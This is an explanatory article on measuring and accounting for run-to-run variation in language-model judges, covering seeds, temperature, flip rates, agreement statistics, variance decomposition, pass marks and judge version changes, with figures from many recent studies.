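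The researchers never ran the models at temperature zero, so the table mostly reflects random sampling, but it does show how often a one-token answer is close. If only two letters are plausible, a model at a temperature of 0.3 passes the nine-out-of-ten test more often than not when the leading letter is ahead by about 0.5 or more. By that rough measure, the lead was below 0.5 on between about a fifth and a half of the questions for the small models, and on only a few percent for the larger ones. At temperature zero, a numerical disturbance of 0.1 or 0.2 would flip only some of those close answers, so a greedy judge that outputs only a score should repeat it more often than the table suggests.

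Pinhanez and colleagues point out that larger models' advantage may come partly from having seen the questions in training. That would not help a judge scoring new text. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, they tested only small models, and consistency at a temperature of 0.3 ranged from 20% to 96%.

Average accuracy barely changed even though individual answers did, because changes on some questions cancelled out changes on others. Llama 3 8B was consistent on only 53% of the questions at 0.3, yet its accuracy averaged 59.0% over the ten runs, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. A team that reruns its judge and compares only the averages could easily miss changes in individual scores.

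### What a seed fixes

People who want repeatable output often set a seed, the starting number for the software's random number generator. The same seed produces the same sequence of numbers, so the software makes the same random draws. At temperature zero the software makes no random draws, so the seed has no effect.

At temperatures above zero, setting a seed fixes the random draws but not the probabilities they are compared with. Suppose the judge gives output B a 4 when the draw is below the probability of "4", and a 3 otherwise. If the draw is 0.52 and the probability is 0.525, the judge returns a 4. If a different batch lowers the probability to 0.515, the same draw gives a 3.

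In *Learn how to use reproducible output (preview)*, Microsoft asked GPT-4o three times for a story about how the universe began, at a temperature of 0.7 and with a limit of 50 tokens. Without a seed, all three stories were different. With the seed 42, the first two were identical, and the third matched them for two sentences and then diverged.

OpenAI says there is a small chance of different responses even when the seed, the settings and the fingerprint all match. Microsoft says some variability in that situation is "not uncommon" and that longer outputs vary more. Neither company gives a rate. OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed setting. According to a user on its developer forum, in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, the newer Responses API has no seed setting, and the older Chat Completions API marks it as deprecated.

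When a fixed seed does make results repeatable, it can make a judge look more certain than it is. At a temperature of 1, output B might get a 4 on every run with seed 42 and a 3 on every run with seed 43. This can happen without anyone choosing a seed. According to vLLM's *Reproducibility*, the software now uses a seed of 0 unless the user sets another, so that results stay consistent between launches even above temperature zero. Someone who runs a judge with this default, restarts the program and gets the same scores may only have repeated the same draws. Changing the seed between runs shows whether the scores stay the same.

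## How to measure a judge's run-to-run variation

How much a judge varies depends on how many of the texts it scores are close calls, so a team has to measure the variation on its own material. To do this, the team scores the same saved texts several times with identical requests, then calculates how often the scores change and by how much. Results in published tests range from almost no variation to nearly random scores, mostly because the tests differ in the texts, the question the judge answers and the judge itself.

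### Running the test

The test starts with a fixed set of outputs, which should be typical of those the judge normally scores. For the support chatbot, a random sample of one week's replies would do. A set of only difficult cases would make almost any judge look inconsistent.

The team sends each text to the judge k times with the same model, prompt and settings. The requests have to match exactly, because a changed prompt can make the judge look inconsistent. In *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?* (2026), which used judges to rate peer reviews, an early check gave a kappa of only 0.09, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers traced the low figure to a prompt that had changed between versions. When Yagubyan tried a second prompt that asked the same question in different words, the favoured answer changed in 5 of 20 cases.

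A fixed seed or a response cache can hide variation. If the judge uses sampling, the seed should change from run to run. Some testing tools save each response and return the saved copy when they receive the same request again, which would make any judge look perfectly consistent.

Ten runs sent within a minute may all be processed under the same server load, so they can miss the variation in scores that changing batches cause. Spreading the runs over a day or more is better, for example by sending two back to back in each of five sessions at different hours. If the back-to-back runs agree but the sessions don't, the cause is something that changes slowly, such as the load or an update by the provider. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) used a similar safeguard in a study of student essays. Its 12 judges each scored the same 12 essays at temperature 0 at the start of data collection,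 at the boundary between days and at the end. Claude Sonnet 4 failed on all 12 essays at a later check because its provider had cut off access partway through the study.

If the judge compares two answers, their order should stay fixed across runs. If the order is shuffled, a judge that always picks the first answer would split its verdicts about evenly between the two. To measure position bias as well, a team can run the pair ten times in each order. Changes within one order are random variation, and a difference between the two orders is position bias.

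Some of the judge's answers will be unreadable, and the team should log them rather than drop them or retry until one parses. These failures probably cluster on particular texts, so dropping them can make a judge look steadier than it is. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B sometimes refused to judge harmful text, and that several models invented the label "somewhat similar" when the prompt allowed only "similar" and "not similar". When a prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning about jailbreak attempts, models of up to 32 billion parameters commonly formatted only 74–85% of their answers correctly. In *Articulate Intuition or Genuine Analysis?*, only 76 of 100 reviews could be compared across three sets of ratings after the researchers removed malformed answers.

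The number of runs needed depends on whether the goal is to check one text or to describe the judge as a whole. Suppose a judge gives a text one score 90% of the time and another score 10% of the time. Three runs on that text would all match 73% of the time, ten runs 35% of the time, and 50 runs less than 1% of the time. Three matching runs are weak evidence that the judge will always give a text the same score. To describe the judge as a whole, scoring more texts helps more than adding runs on the same texts. Haldar and Hockenmaier tried up to ten runs in early experiments, found that the number of runs had no significant effect on their estimate of a judge's consistency, and settled on three.

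The test is usually cheap. Frohn (2026) estimated in *The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* that 1,000 judgments of short student conversations cost between $0.27 and $6.12 in March 2026, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. At those prices, ten runs on 200 texts would cost about $0.50 to $12.

### Flip rate and standard deviation

Suppose the judge scores output B, the correct reply about the refund, ten times and returns 4, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4. The flip rate is the share of runs that differ from the most common score:

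flip rate = 1 − (number of runs with the most common score) / k = 1 − 8/10 = 0.2

The standard deviation measures how far the scores lie from their average, which here is 3.8. Each of the eight 4s is 0.2 above it and each of the two 3s is 0.8 below. The squared distances add up to 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.6. Dividing by k − 1 = 9 gives 0.178, and the square root of that is 0.42. (Some software divides by k instead, which gives 0.40, so a report should state which it used.)

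The flip rate measures only how often the score changes, while the standard deviation also reflects the size of the change. If the judge had returned 1s instead of 3s, the flip rate would still be 0.2, but the standard deviation would be 1.26. The flip rate is more useful for pairwise verdicts and yes/no labels, which have no natural distance between outcomes.

The flip rate here is 0.2, but two runs picked at random from the ten disagree 36% of the time, because 16 of the 45 possible pairs consist of a 4 and a 3. Yagubyan takes an average flip rate of about 14% to mean that one in seven evaluations would change if rerun. For the judge GPT-4o-mini, however, the per-question flip rates in the paper's appendix imply that two runs would disagree on at least 18% of questions.

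Flip rates from different numbers of runs aren't quite comparable either. An item whose verdict is a coin toss has an average flip rate of 0.25 over three runs, 0.38 over ten and 0.44 over 50, because the most common verdict in a small sample is partly luck. The share of items with identical scores on every run falls as runs are added. The rate at which pairs of runs disagree doesn't depend on the number of runs in this way.

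### Why raw agreement misleads

Suppose a judge checks 100 chatbot replies for factual errors in two separate runs. Each run flags five replies, but only two replies are flagged in both. The runs agree on 94% of the replies, mostly because neither run flagged 92 of them. The 94% figure overstates how consistently the judge finds errors, since three of the five replies flagged in the first run were not flagged in the second.

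Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement with the amount that chance would produce:

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the average disagreement between two runs on the same item. Dₑ is the average disagreement between two scores drawn at random from all the scores in the test. When runs always agree, Dₒ is 0 and α is 1. When they agree no more often than random draws would, α is 0.

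In the example, Dₒ is 0.06. Flags make up 5% of the verdicts, so two verdicts drawn at random disagree 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of the time. That makes Dₑ 0.095 and α = 1 − 0.06/0.095 = 0.37. If the judge had flagged half the replies and still disagreed with itself on six, Dₑ would be 0.5 and α would be 0.88. Haldar and Hockenmaier give an example in which one label makes up 95% of verdicts. Chance alone then produces 90.5% agreement, so a judge that agrees with itself 90% of the time does worse than chance.

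Alpha can also account for how far apart two scores are. For labels such as "consistent" and "inconsistent", any disagreement counts as 1. For numerical scores, the usual distance is the squared difference, so scores of 4 and 3 have a distance of 1, while scores of 4 and 1 have a distance of 9. On MT-Bench, Haldar and Hockenmaier used a version for ranked categories, which treats the disagreement between a win and a tie as smaller than that between a win and a loss. They call a judge's agreement with itself self-reliability and cite 0.8 as the commonly accepted threshold for good agreement.

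Correcting agreement for chance changes little when the labels are balanced. Biskupski and Kleber ran 12 judges five times each at temperature 0 on yes/no questions with similar numbers of each answer. The lowest raw agreement was 95.54%. They reported only raw agreement because a chance-corrected measure led to the same conclusions.

Alpha also depends on how much the texts differ from one another. The intraclass correlation (ICC), a related measure for numerical scores, illustrates this. It is roughly the share of the total variation in scores that comes from differences between texts rather than between runs. Suppose a judge's scores for each text have a standard deviation of 0.42 across runs, as in the worked item. If the texts' average scores have a standard deviation of 1.2, the ICC is about 0.89. If the texts are all of similar quality and their averages have a standard deviation of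 only 0.4, the ICC falls to 0.47, although the judge is just as steady. A low alpha or ICC can therefore mean an unsteady judge or a set of similar texts, and the per-item standard deviation helps to tell which.

### Close answers and shuffled order

Yagubyan's *The Coin Flip Judge?* (June 2026) has the most runs per item of the studies here, with 50 for each of its 29 pairs of answers at a temperature of 1. Its two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, are older OpenAI models. Yagubyan chose pairs in which both answers were good, so the results are a stress test and not an estimate of how much the judges vary in ordinary use.

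The average flip rate was 13.3% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.9% for GPT-4.1-mini, but few questions were near the average. The median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. Eight questions never flipped for GPT-4o-mini and ten never did for GPT-4.1-mini, while each judge had another eight with flip rates above 20%. Most of the instability was in coding, writing and reasoning tasks, and verdicts rarely changed on knowledge questions. The highest flip rate was 56%, which is possible because the judge could also declare a tie, and with three possible outcomes the most common one can have less than half the runs.

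Yagubyan shuffled the answers between trials, which makes it hard to separate position bias from random variation. The paper uses "A" for both the answer shown first and the answer GPT-4o-mini wrote, but these can't always be the same answer if the order changed. GPT-4o-mini favoured A on 21 of 29 questions, and Yagubyan acknowledges that it may have preferred the first position or its own model's writing.

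At temperature 0, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to numerical differences on the servers. But Yagubyan describes this test only as a repeat of the pairwise comparison with ten trials, which implies that the order of the answers still changed. The distribution of GPT-4.1-mini's flips also suggests this. They all came from 7 of the 29 questions, where the flip rate averaged about 33%. A judge that always chose the first answer would average 38% over ten shuffled trials, whereas rounding errors would have to produce nearly even splits on a quarter of the questions. If the order did change, 2.8% and 7.9% overstate the random variation at temperature 0.

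Yagubyan also simulated how many runs a majority vote needs to recover the most common verdict from 50 trials. A single run matched it 86.6% of the time. On average, a majority of 3 runs matched it about 90% of the time, and a majority of 11 matched it 95% of the time. For the 15 least stable questions, it took 15 runs to reach 90%, and even 50 weren't enough for 95%. The most common verdict can still be wrong, and if the judge is equally likely to give either verdict on a question, there is no stable verdict to recover.

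The same judges also marked each answer separately, so position couldn't affect those marks. Repeated marks for the same answer had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a ten-point scale, which gives a single mark a 95% margin of error of about 1.2 points. The ICC was 0.58 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.77 for GPT-4.1-mini. Both ICCs are probably lower than they would be on ordinary work, because the answers averaged 9.3 and 9.4 out of ten and so differed little from one another.

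*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how the closeness of two answers affects a judge's consistency. The study used 650 questions with six answers each. In the easy version, six models of very different ability wrote the answers. In the hard version, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote all six. Each of 13 judges saw every pair in both orders, and a judge was inconsistent on a pair if it didn't reach the same verdict on the two answers both times. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most consistent judge, inconsistency rose from 7.2% of easy pairs to 25.0% of hard ones. For GPT-5-Chat it rose from 14.3% to 43.6%. Across all the judges the increase was around 200%. These rates combine position bias with randomness, but the judges, prompt and questions were the same in both versions, so the closeness of the answers is the most likely cause of the rise.

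### Self-reliability and accuracy on the same texts

In *Rating Roulette* (October 2025), Haldar and Hockenmaier scored the same texts with three judges, all open-weight models that are now old: Llama 3.1 70B, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model, and Qwen 3 32B. Each judge scored every text three times at a temperature of 0.6. On SummaC, the researchers also compared the judges' labels with human ones. They reported balanced accuracy, which is the average of a judge's accuracy on consistent summaries and its accuracy on inconsistent ones.

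| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | Accuracy, single run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

No judge reached 0.8 on either benchmark. The judges with more consistent scores across runs were also more accurate, although three judges are too few to establish a rule. Biskupski and Kleber found that a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, was more consistent at temperature 0 than GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 70B.

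Haldar and Hockenmaier's table only weakly supports their conclusion that turning off sampling hurts accuracy. Accuracy fell by 0.7 points for Llama, 0.5 for DeepSeek and 0.2 for Qwen, and none of these losses exceeded the standard deviation of a single run's accuracy, which was 2.06, 0.50 and 0.32 points respectively. A majority vote raised accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 points, which is more than one standard deviation for all three judges and several for two of them.

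A judge's run-to-run variation also depends on what it is asked to rate. The same three models also rated summaries from 1 to 5 on four qualities. The DeepSeek and Qwen judges' scores were highly reliable from run to run for coherence and consistency but very unreliable for fluency, even though the summaries and scale were the same. Adding worked examples to the prompt or asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help.

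### Temperature, spread and ranking

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (Bohacek, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured how temperature affects a numerical score. A judge rated how much each of 30 replies flattered the user, on a scale from −10 to +10, five times at each of three temperatures. Elsewhere, the paper uses Gemini 2.5 Flash, another older model, as the judge for this scale.

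| Temperature | Mean standard deviation per reply | Median standard deviation per reply | Rank correlation with the intended level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 1.01 | 0.45 | 0.88 |

The mean spread grew about fifteenfold, but at a temperature of 0.5 at least half of the replies still got the same score every time. As with Yagubyan's questions, a minority of close cases produced most of the variation.

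The ranking held partly because the test was easy. Ten of the replies came from a set written to reject the user's view, ten were neutral and ten were extravagantly flattering. In the full collection, the average scores for those three kinds were −9.2, 6.0 and 9.5. The researchers also averaged five runs before ranking, so a one-point spread could seldom move a reply from one group to another. The result doesn't show that a judge would rank 30 replies of similar quality consistently.

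Small increases in temperature may have little effect on a judge's scores. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), raising the temperature of Claude Haiku 4.5 from 0 to 0.3 changed its scores by 0.21 on average, and the rank correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.96.

### Newer judges, and why the studies disagree

The newest judges with published repeat-run figures date from late 2025 and early 2026. The studies that report these figures did not test GPT-6, Gemini 4 or the Claude 5 models. Several of those newer models don't accept a temperature setting, so results at temperature 0 wouldn't apply to them.

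Three studies found high consistency. In April 2026, Frohn, of the education non-profit Khan Academy, had four models score 900 conversations in which students explained their answers to a maths problem. Each model decided whether each student had met two or three specific criteria, making 2,100 yes/no decisions per run. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues, 2026) had judges give marks out of ten to 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions, with the official grading rules and a reference answer in the prompt. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* used Claude Haiku 4.5 to score how well aligned other models' answers were.

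| Judge | What it scored | Runs | Temperature | Agreement with itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | Maths criteria, yes/no | 7 | 1 | Kappa 0.89 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Maths criteria, yes/no | 7 | 1 | Kappa 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | Maths criteria, yes/no | 7 | 1 | Kappa 0.94 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | Maths criteria, yes/no | 7 | 1 | Kappa 0.97 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Bar-exam answers, 0–10 | 3 | 0 | Alpha 0.88 |
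| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Bar-exam answers, 0–10 | 3 | 0 | Alpha 0.95 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Bar-exam answers, 0–10 | 3 | 0 | Alpha 0.998 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Alignment of answers | 3 | 0 | 94% of scores identical, ICC 0.98 |

Frohn's figures are the most striking because they come from the highest temperature. With two possible verdicts, a kappa of 0.89 means that two runs disagreed on at most about 6% of criteria, and 0.97 means at most about 2%. Increasing the number of votes from one to seven did not significantly improve accuracy, because there was little variation for voting to remove.

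Frohn found that GPT-5.4 Nano's agreement with human raters was a kappa of 0.75 for a single run at temperature 1 but only 0.56 at temperature 0. This is hard to reconcile with Frohn's other results, because a judge whose verdicts vary so little between runs at temperature 1 should give nearly the same verdicts at temperature 0. Something other than sampling may have differed between the two conditions. The larger GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview showed almost no difference between the two temperatures.

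Other tests from 2026 found much more variation. In *MMDeepResearch-Bench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro scored saved research reports five times each at a temperature of 0.2. For one part of the scoring, alpha was 0.28 on reports written by Gemini 3.1 Pro and 0.15 on reports by GPT-5.4. These values may be low partly because the reports in each group were similar, since one model wrote them all. But the standard deviation was 16–18% of the average score, so the judge's scores did vary between runs. On a separate pass/fail check, pairs of runs agreed only 73.3% of the time.

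The same judge was far more consistent in *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), where it scored 20 of GPT-5's solutions to a spacecraft-trajectory competition five times each at its default settings. The ICC for a single run was 0.75, with a confidence interval from 0.59 to 0.87. The difference must come from the texts, the scoring instructions or the settings. Temperature doesn't explain it, because the scores were less consistent at the lower temperature.

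Much of the disagreement between studies comes from how close the compared texts were. Yagubyan selected close pairs, while Bohacek and colleagues selected replies from opposite extremes, and Feng and colleagues showed how much that choice matters. The scale also affects variation, because a yes/no judge has one boundary where its verdict can change and a judge marking out of ten has several, although a change between neighbouring marks is less serious. But a narrow scale doesn't guarantee stable verdicts. SummaC and Frohn's maths criteria both require a yes/no decision, yet alpha on SummaC was as low as 0.33. Frohn's prompt named one specific thing to look for, which may leave fewer cases near the boundary than asking generally whether a summary is consistent.

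The last factor is the judge model. Haldar and Hockenmaier's three models had alphas from 0.33 to 0.79 on the same texts, and GPT-5.4 Nano was less consistent than GPT-5.4 in Frohn's test. The newer judges in the table above are more consistent than most of the older ones, but they had clearer tasks. No study has run both generations on the same close pairs with the order fixed.

Average scores can hide nearly all run-to-run variation. In *ListQA* (2026), the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B scored 9,045 answers from each of three models five times at a temperature of 0.7. Between 10% and 14% of the answers got a different score on at least one run, but no model's average moved by more than 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1. Averages are less stable on smaller tests. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark that uses the older GPT-4o mini as its judge, repeated its scoring ten times on 200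 items per task. The 95% confidence intervals for its averages were between 0.009 and 0.021 wide, about the size of the gaps between neighbouring models in its ranking.

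## What the variation costs when systems are compared

Teams usually compare two chatbots by their average scores. Each average depends on which items the team tested and on the scores the judge gave them on that run. Averaging over repeated runs reduces only the variation from the judge, and the variation from the choice of items is often larger.

### Variation between items and between runs

Suppose a team scores n items k times each and averages all the scores. If the items are a random sample and the judge's random errors on different items are unrelated, then

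variance of the mean = (between-item variance)/n + (within-item variance)/(nk)

The between-item variance measures how much the items' long-run average scores differ from one another. The within-item variance measures how much repeated scores for the same item differ, and equals the square of the per-item standard deviation from a repeated-run test. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. About 95% of the time, the measured average falls within two standard errors of the average over all the items the team might have tested.

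If a judge's scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 between items and 0.5 between runs, the mean score from one run on 200 items has a variance of 1.0²/200 + 0.5²/200 = 0.00625 and a standard error of 0.079.

| Items | Runs per item | Judgments | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.079 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 0.072 |
| 200 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.071 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 0.056 |

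Scoring every item five times instead of once takes 800 extra judgments and barely reduces the standard error. Scoring 38 more items once each would reduce it about as much. Even unlimited runs would reduce it only as much as adding 50 items, because extra runs don't reduce the variation between items.

A team can estimate both variances from the same repeated-run test. The average of the per-item variances estimates the within-item variance. The variance of the items' average scores slightly overestimates the between-item variance, because an average of k runs still contains some run-to-run noise. The team corrects for this by subtracting (within-item variance)/k.

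### Re-scoring the same outputs

With frozen outputs, the items stay the same, so only the second term matters. One run on 200 items then has a standard error of 0.5/√200 = 0.035, and the difference between two separate runs has a standard error √2 times as large, or 0.05. Re-scoring the same 200 outputs can therefore move the average by about 0.1 in either direction (the 95% range). If each average comes from five runs, the range shrinks to about 0.04 in either direction.

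In the earlier example, a support chatbot's average fell from 4.3 on Monday to 4.1 on Tuesday. If the test had 200 replies and the judge's scores for the same reply had a standard deviation of 0.5, that fall is four standard errors, too large for the judge's random variation to explain. Either the replies got worse or something else lowered the judge's scores. Random variation could easily explain a fall from 4.3 to 4.25.

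The same noise can reverse a ranking. If the judge's long-run average score is 0.05 higher for one system's saved outputs than for another's, a single run on each system still ranks the higher-scoring system second 16% of the time. Five runs on each reduce that to about 1%.

### When extra items beat extra runs

For a fixed number of judgments, new items always beat repeat runs, because nk stays the same in the second term while n grows in the first. The exception is when items are expensive, for example because an expert has to write a reference answer for each one. If a new item costs as much as r judge calls, the number of runs that gives the smallest standard error for the money is

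k = (within-item standard deviation / between-item standard deviation) × √r

With the standard deviations above, the best number of runs per item is k = 0.5 × √r, where r is the cost of an item divided by the cost of a judge call. If an item costs as much as 100 judge calls, five runs are best. Because k must be a whole number, a second run is worthwhile only when an item costs more than eight judge calls.

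Repeated judge runs matter more when a team compares two similar systems on the same questions. Both systems tend to do well on easy questions and badly on hard ones, so subtracting their scores question by question removes much of the between-item variation. The judge's noise remains, and it now comes from two scores per question instead of one. Suppose the two systems' long-run scores have a correlation of 0.9 across questions. The variance of the true differences is 2 × 1.0² × (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, and the judge's noise adds 2 × 0.5² = 0.5. On 200 shared questions, the standard error of the gap between the systems is 0.059 with one run and 0.039 with five. One run on 400 questions gives 0.042, so here five runs give a slightly lower standard error than doubling the questions, but they need 2.5 times as many judgments. If each system had answered a different set of 200 questions, the standard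 error with one run would have been 0.112.

*MARO* (Khoeurn, Oh and colleagues, 2026) uses question-by-question differences to compare a five-agent system for answering questions about Korean policy reports with a simpler one. The test had 100 questions, and each system answered them three times. On a scale from 0 to 2, the five-agent system led on completeness by 0.226, with a 95% interval from 0.115 to 0.344. It led on correctness by 0.060, with an interval from −0.080 to 0.200. The correctness difference fell to −0.010 when the judge was shown less of the system's working, and to −0.118 when a different model generated the answers. These changes come from the set-up, not from rerunning the judge, but the reversal is not surprising because the original correctness interval already included zero.

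### Pass marks

When a system has to reach a pass mark, a small change in its score can change the decision. Suppose a company releases a new chatbot only if its average score is at least 4.0, and the judge's long-run average for the saved replies is 4.03. With 200 replies and the same noise, a single run falls below 4.0 about 20% of the time, and the average of five runs does so about 3% of the time. If the long-run average is exactly 4.0, the result falls below the pass mark about half the time, however many runs the team averages.

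For a single text, the way the team combines the runs can matter more than the number of runs. Output B, the correct reply about the refund, got a 4 in eight runs out of ten and a 3 in the other two. If a text needs a 4 to pass, a single run fails Output B 20% of the time, and a majority vote of five runs fails it 6% of the time. But if the team averages the five scores and requires at least 4, one 3 is enough to fail the text, so it fails 67% of the time. With a pass mark of 3.5 for the average, one 3 would not fail it.

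### MÖVE: 39 models in a narrow ranking

*MÖVE*, the German public-sector benchmark published in June 2026, ranks 39 models on summarization, question answering and topic extraction. In the repeated runs described earlier, the 95% intervals were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, even though the judge, GPT-4o mini, ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed.

The formula gives a similar figure. Repeated scores for one item had a standard deviation of roughly 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the standard error for 200 items is 0.0035 and a 95% interval for one run's average is about 0.014 wide. In the question-answering ranking, 39 models score between 0.49 and 0.70, so the average gap is less than 0.006. A rerun could therefore reorder many neighbours, although it would rarely move a model from the bottom of the table to the top. The published ranking probably varies less than this, at least for summarization,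 because the benchmark combines the judge's scores with metrics that don't use a judge.

The choice of test items also makes the ranking less certain. The researchers resampled the items to measure how much each model's score depended on them. In question answering, only 2 of the 38 pairs of models next to each other in the ranking had separate intervals, and the top model's interval overlapped with those of 15 others. In summarization, 7 pairs had separate intervals and Mistral Large 3 was a clear winner. Part of the overlap arose because the benchmark gives every dataset equal weight, including one with only 40 items. When the researchers weighted the datasets by size instead, the top group in question answering shrank from 16 models to 4. They kept the equal weights to preserve the influence of the data they had built for German public administration, and they recommend reading the rankings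 as broad tiers.

GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Large 3 each scored the same 200 samples per metric, and their scores for one sample differed by two to four times as much as repeated scores from GPT-4o mini did. On faithfulness, which measures whether an answer sticks to its source, Mistral Large 3 gave an average of 0.898 and GPT-4o mini 0.823. GPT-4o mini marked an answer down unless the source stated the causal link outright, while Llama accepted reasonable inferences. The judges also ordered the samples differently, with average rank correlations between 0.43 and 0.68, so another judge could have ranked the systems differently. A constant difference in strictness would not change the ranking, because it would affect every system's score equally.

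### An audit of essay-scoring judges

Sunkavalli's August 2026 study, cited earlier for its repeated checks on 12 fixed essays, also separated these sources of variation on a much larger scale. Twelve judges from Anthropic, Amazon, Meta and Alibaba's Qwen scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's university entrance exam, and 11 of them also scored 1,400 English essays. Each judge scored each essay at least three times at a temperature of 0.7. Sunkavalli registered the hypotheses and decision rules before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards. The panel included no OpenAI or Google models.

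The study's measure of reliability is the intraclass correlation described earlier, applied to the average of k runs:

φ(k) = (essay variance) / (essay variance + run variance/k)

The worked example above, with standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.5, has a reliability of 0.80 with one run and 0.89 with two. On the Portuguese essays, nine of the 12 judges reached 0.80 with a single run and the other three needed two.

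Much of the remaining variation came from the temperature. Sunkavalli re-scored some of the essays at temperature 0 and estimated that the setting of 0.7 had caused between 38% and 100% of the run-to-run variance, depending on the judge. One judge gave identical scores every time at temperature 0. No judge's average moved by more than 9 points on the exam's 1,000-point scale, so the temperature barely affected how strict the judges were.

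Strictness differed far more between judges. Compared with the human scores, Llama 3.3 70B was 30 points more generous on average and Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 189 points harsher. But all 12 judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Taking the same number of points off every essay doesn't change a judge's correlation, so a team that picked its judge by correlation alone could get scores that are off by almost a fifth of the scale without noticing.

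Strictness also changed when a provider released a new version. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models on the Portuguese essays.

| Older judge | Newer judge | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite | Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
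| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The study's average run variance implies that the average score over 977 essays would typically differ by about 2 points between two runs of the same judge, and rarely by more than 4. Even the smallest score change between versions in the table is several times larger. The direction isn't predictable either, because Claude Sonnet became more generous with one release and much harsher with the next. All the models ran on Amazon's hosting service, so a change in the hosting software may account for part of any shift.

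A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two years would see its average fall by 133 points with no change in the students' writing. Extra runs wouldn't help, because every run would include the same shift. When Sunkavalli corrected each version against 100 essays with human scores, the false decline disappeared on average, with a typical error of about 7 points. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was usually enough to detect four of the five changes, but detecting the 19-point change took about 100 essays.

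Reliable scores weren't necessarily accurate. Two trained people had marked each English essay, so Sunkavalli could check whether a judge agreed with one of them as closely as they agreed with each other. The best judge did so on only one of the four essay sets. On another, its typical error was 3.54 points, compared with 1.88 between the two people.

With a pass mark of 600 on the Portuguese essays, Nova Lite failed 56% of all essays despite their passing human scores. Correcting its average score against 100 human-scored essays reduced this to 10%, but the corrected judge also passed 16% that had failing human scores. It still disagreed with the human results on more than a quarter of the essays. The human scores came from practice websites and contain errors, so some of these disagreements may not be errors by the judge.

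### When the judge is no longer available

A published score is hard to check if nobody can run the judge that produced it. OpenAI lists 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4 was the judge in both of the 2023 papers that made scoring with language models standard. OpenAI plans to shut down GPT-5 and o3 on 11 December 2026, 16 months after it released the August 2025 version of GPT-5. GPT-4o mini, the judge for *MÖVE*, has no announced shutdown date.

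Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. In August 2025, for example, it announced that its Claude Sonnet 3.5 models would be retired that October. Requests to a retired model fail, so a team can measure the gap between an old judge and its replacement only while both still work, by scoring its saved outputs with each. Once the old model is retired, a new system's score from the new judge can't be compared directly with the old judge's scores.

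A rerun may not reproduce published numbers even while the model is still available. *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering* (2025) describes reruns of published experiments that used commercial models, mostly to do a task rather than to judge. For one experiment, 21 of the original values fell outside the 95% intervals from the new runs, although the trends were the same. The new runs differed little from one another, which suggests that something other than random variation explains the gap from the original values. Another original study didn't state which model version it used, so nobody could be sure of repeating it with the same one.

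### Scores that feed a later analysis

Researchers also use model-generated scores as data, for example to test whether companies with gloomier annual reports have lower returns, and variation in the scores then affects their results. If a noisy score is the explanatory variable in a simple regression and its errors are random, the estimated slope shrinks towards zero, on average by the same factor φ(k) as in the essay study. With the standard deviations of 1.0 and 0.5, the slope is 20% too small with one run and about 5% too small with five. If the noisy score is the outcome instead, the slope is right on average but less precise. Yes/no labels are harder to correct because their errors depend on the true label, so a truly negative text can only be mislabelled as positive.

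In *Randomness In Large Language Models*, Coqueret, Llull and colleagues (2026) had language models classify the sentiment of corporate filings and traced how the varying labels affected regressions. They concluded that researchers should treat a model's output as a draw from a distribution, not a fixed measurement, and proposed a reporting standard on that basis. Kim found that, in financial research, measures from a single run can produce unstable coefficients and results that look statistically significant when they aren't.

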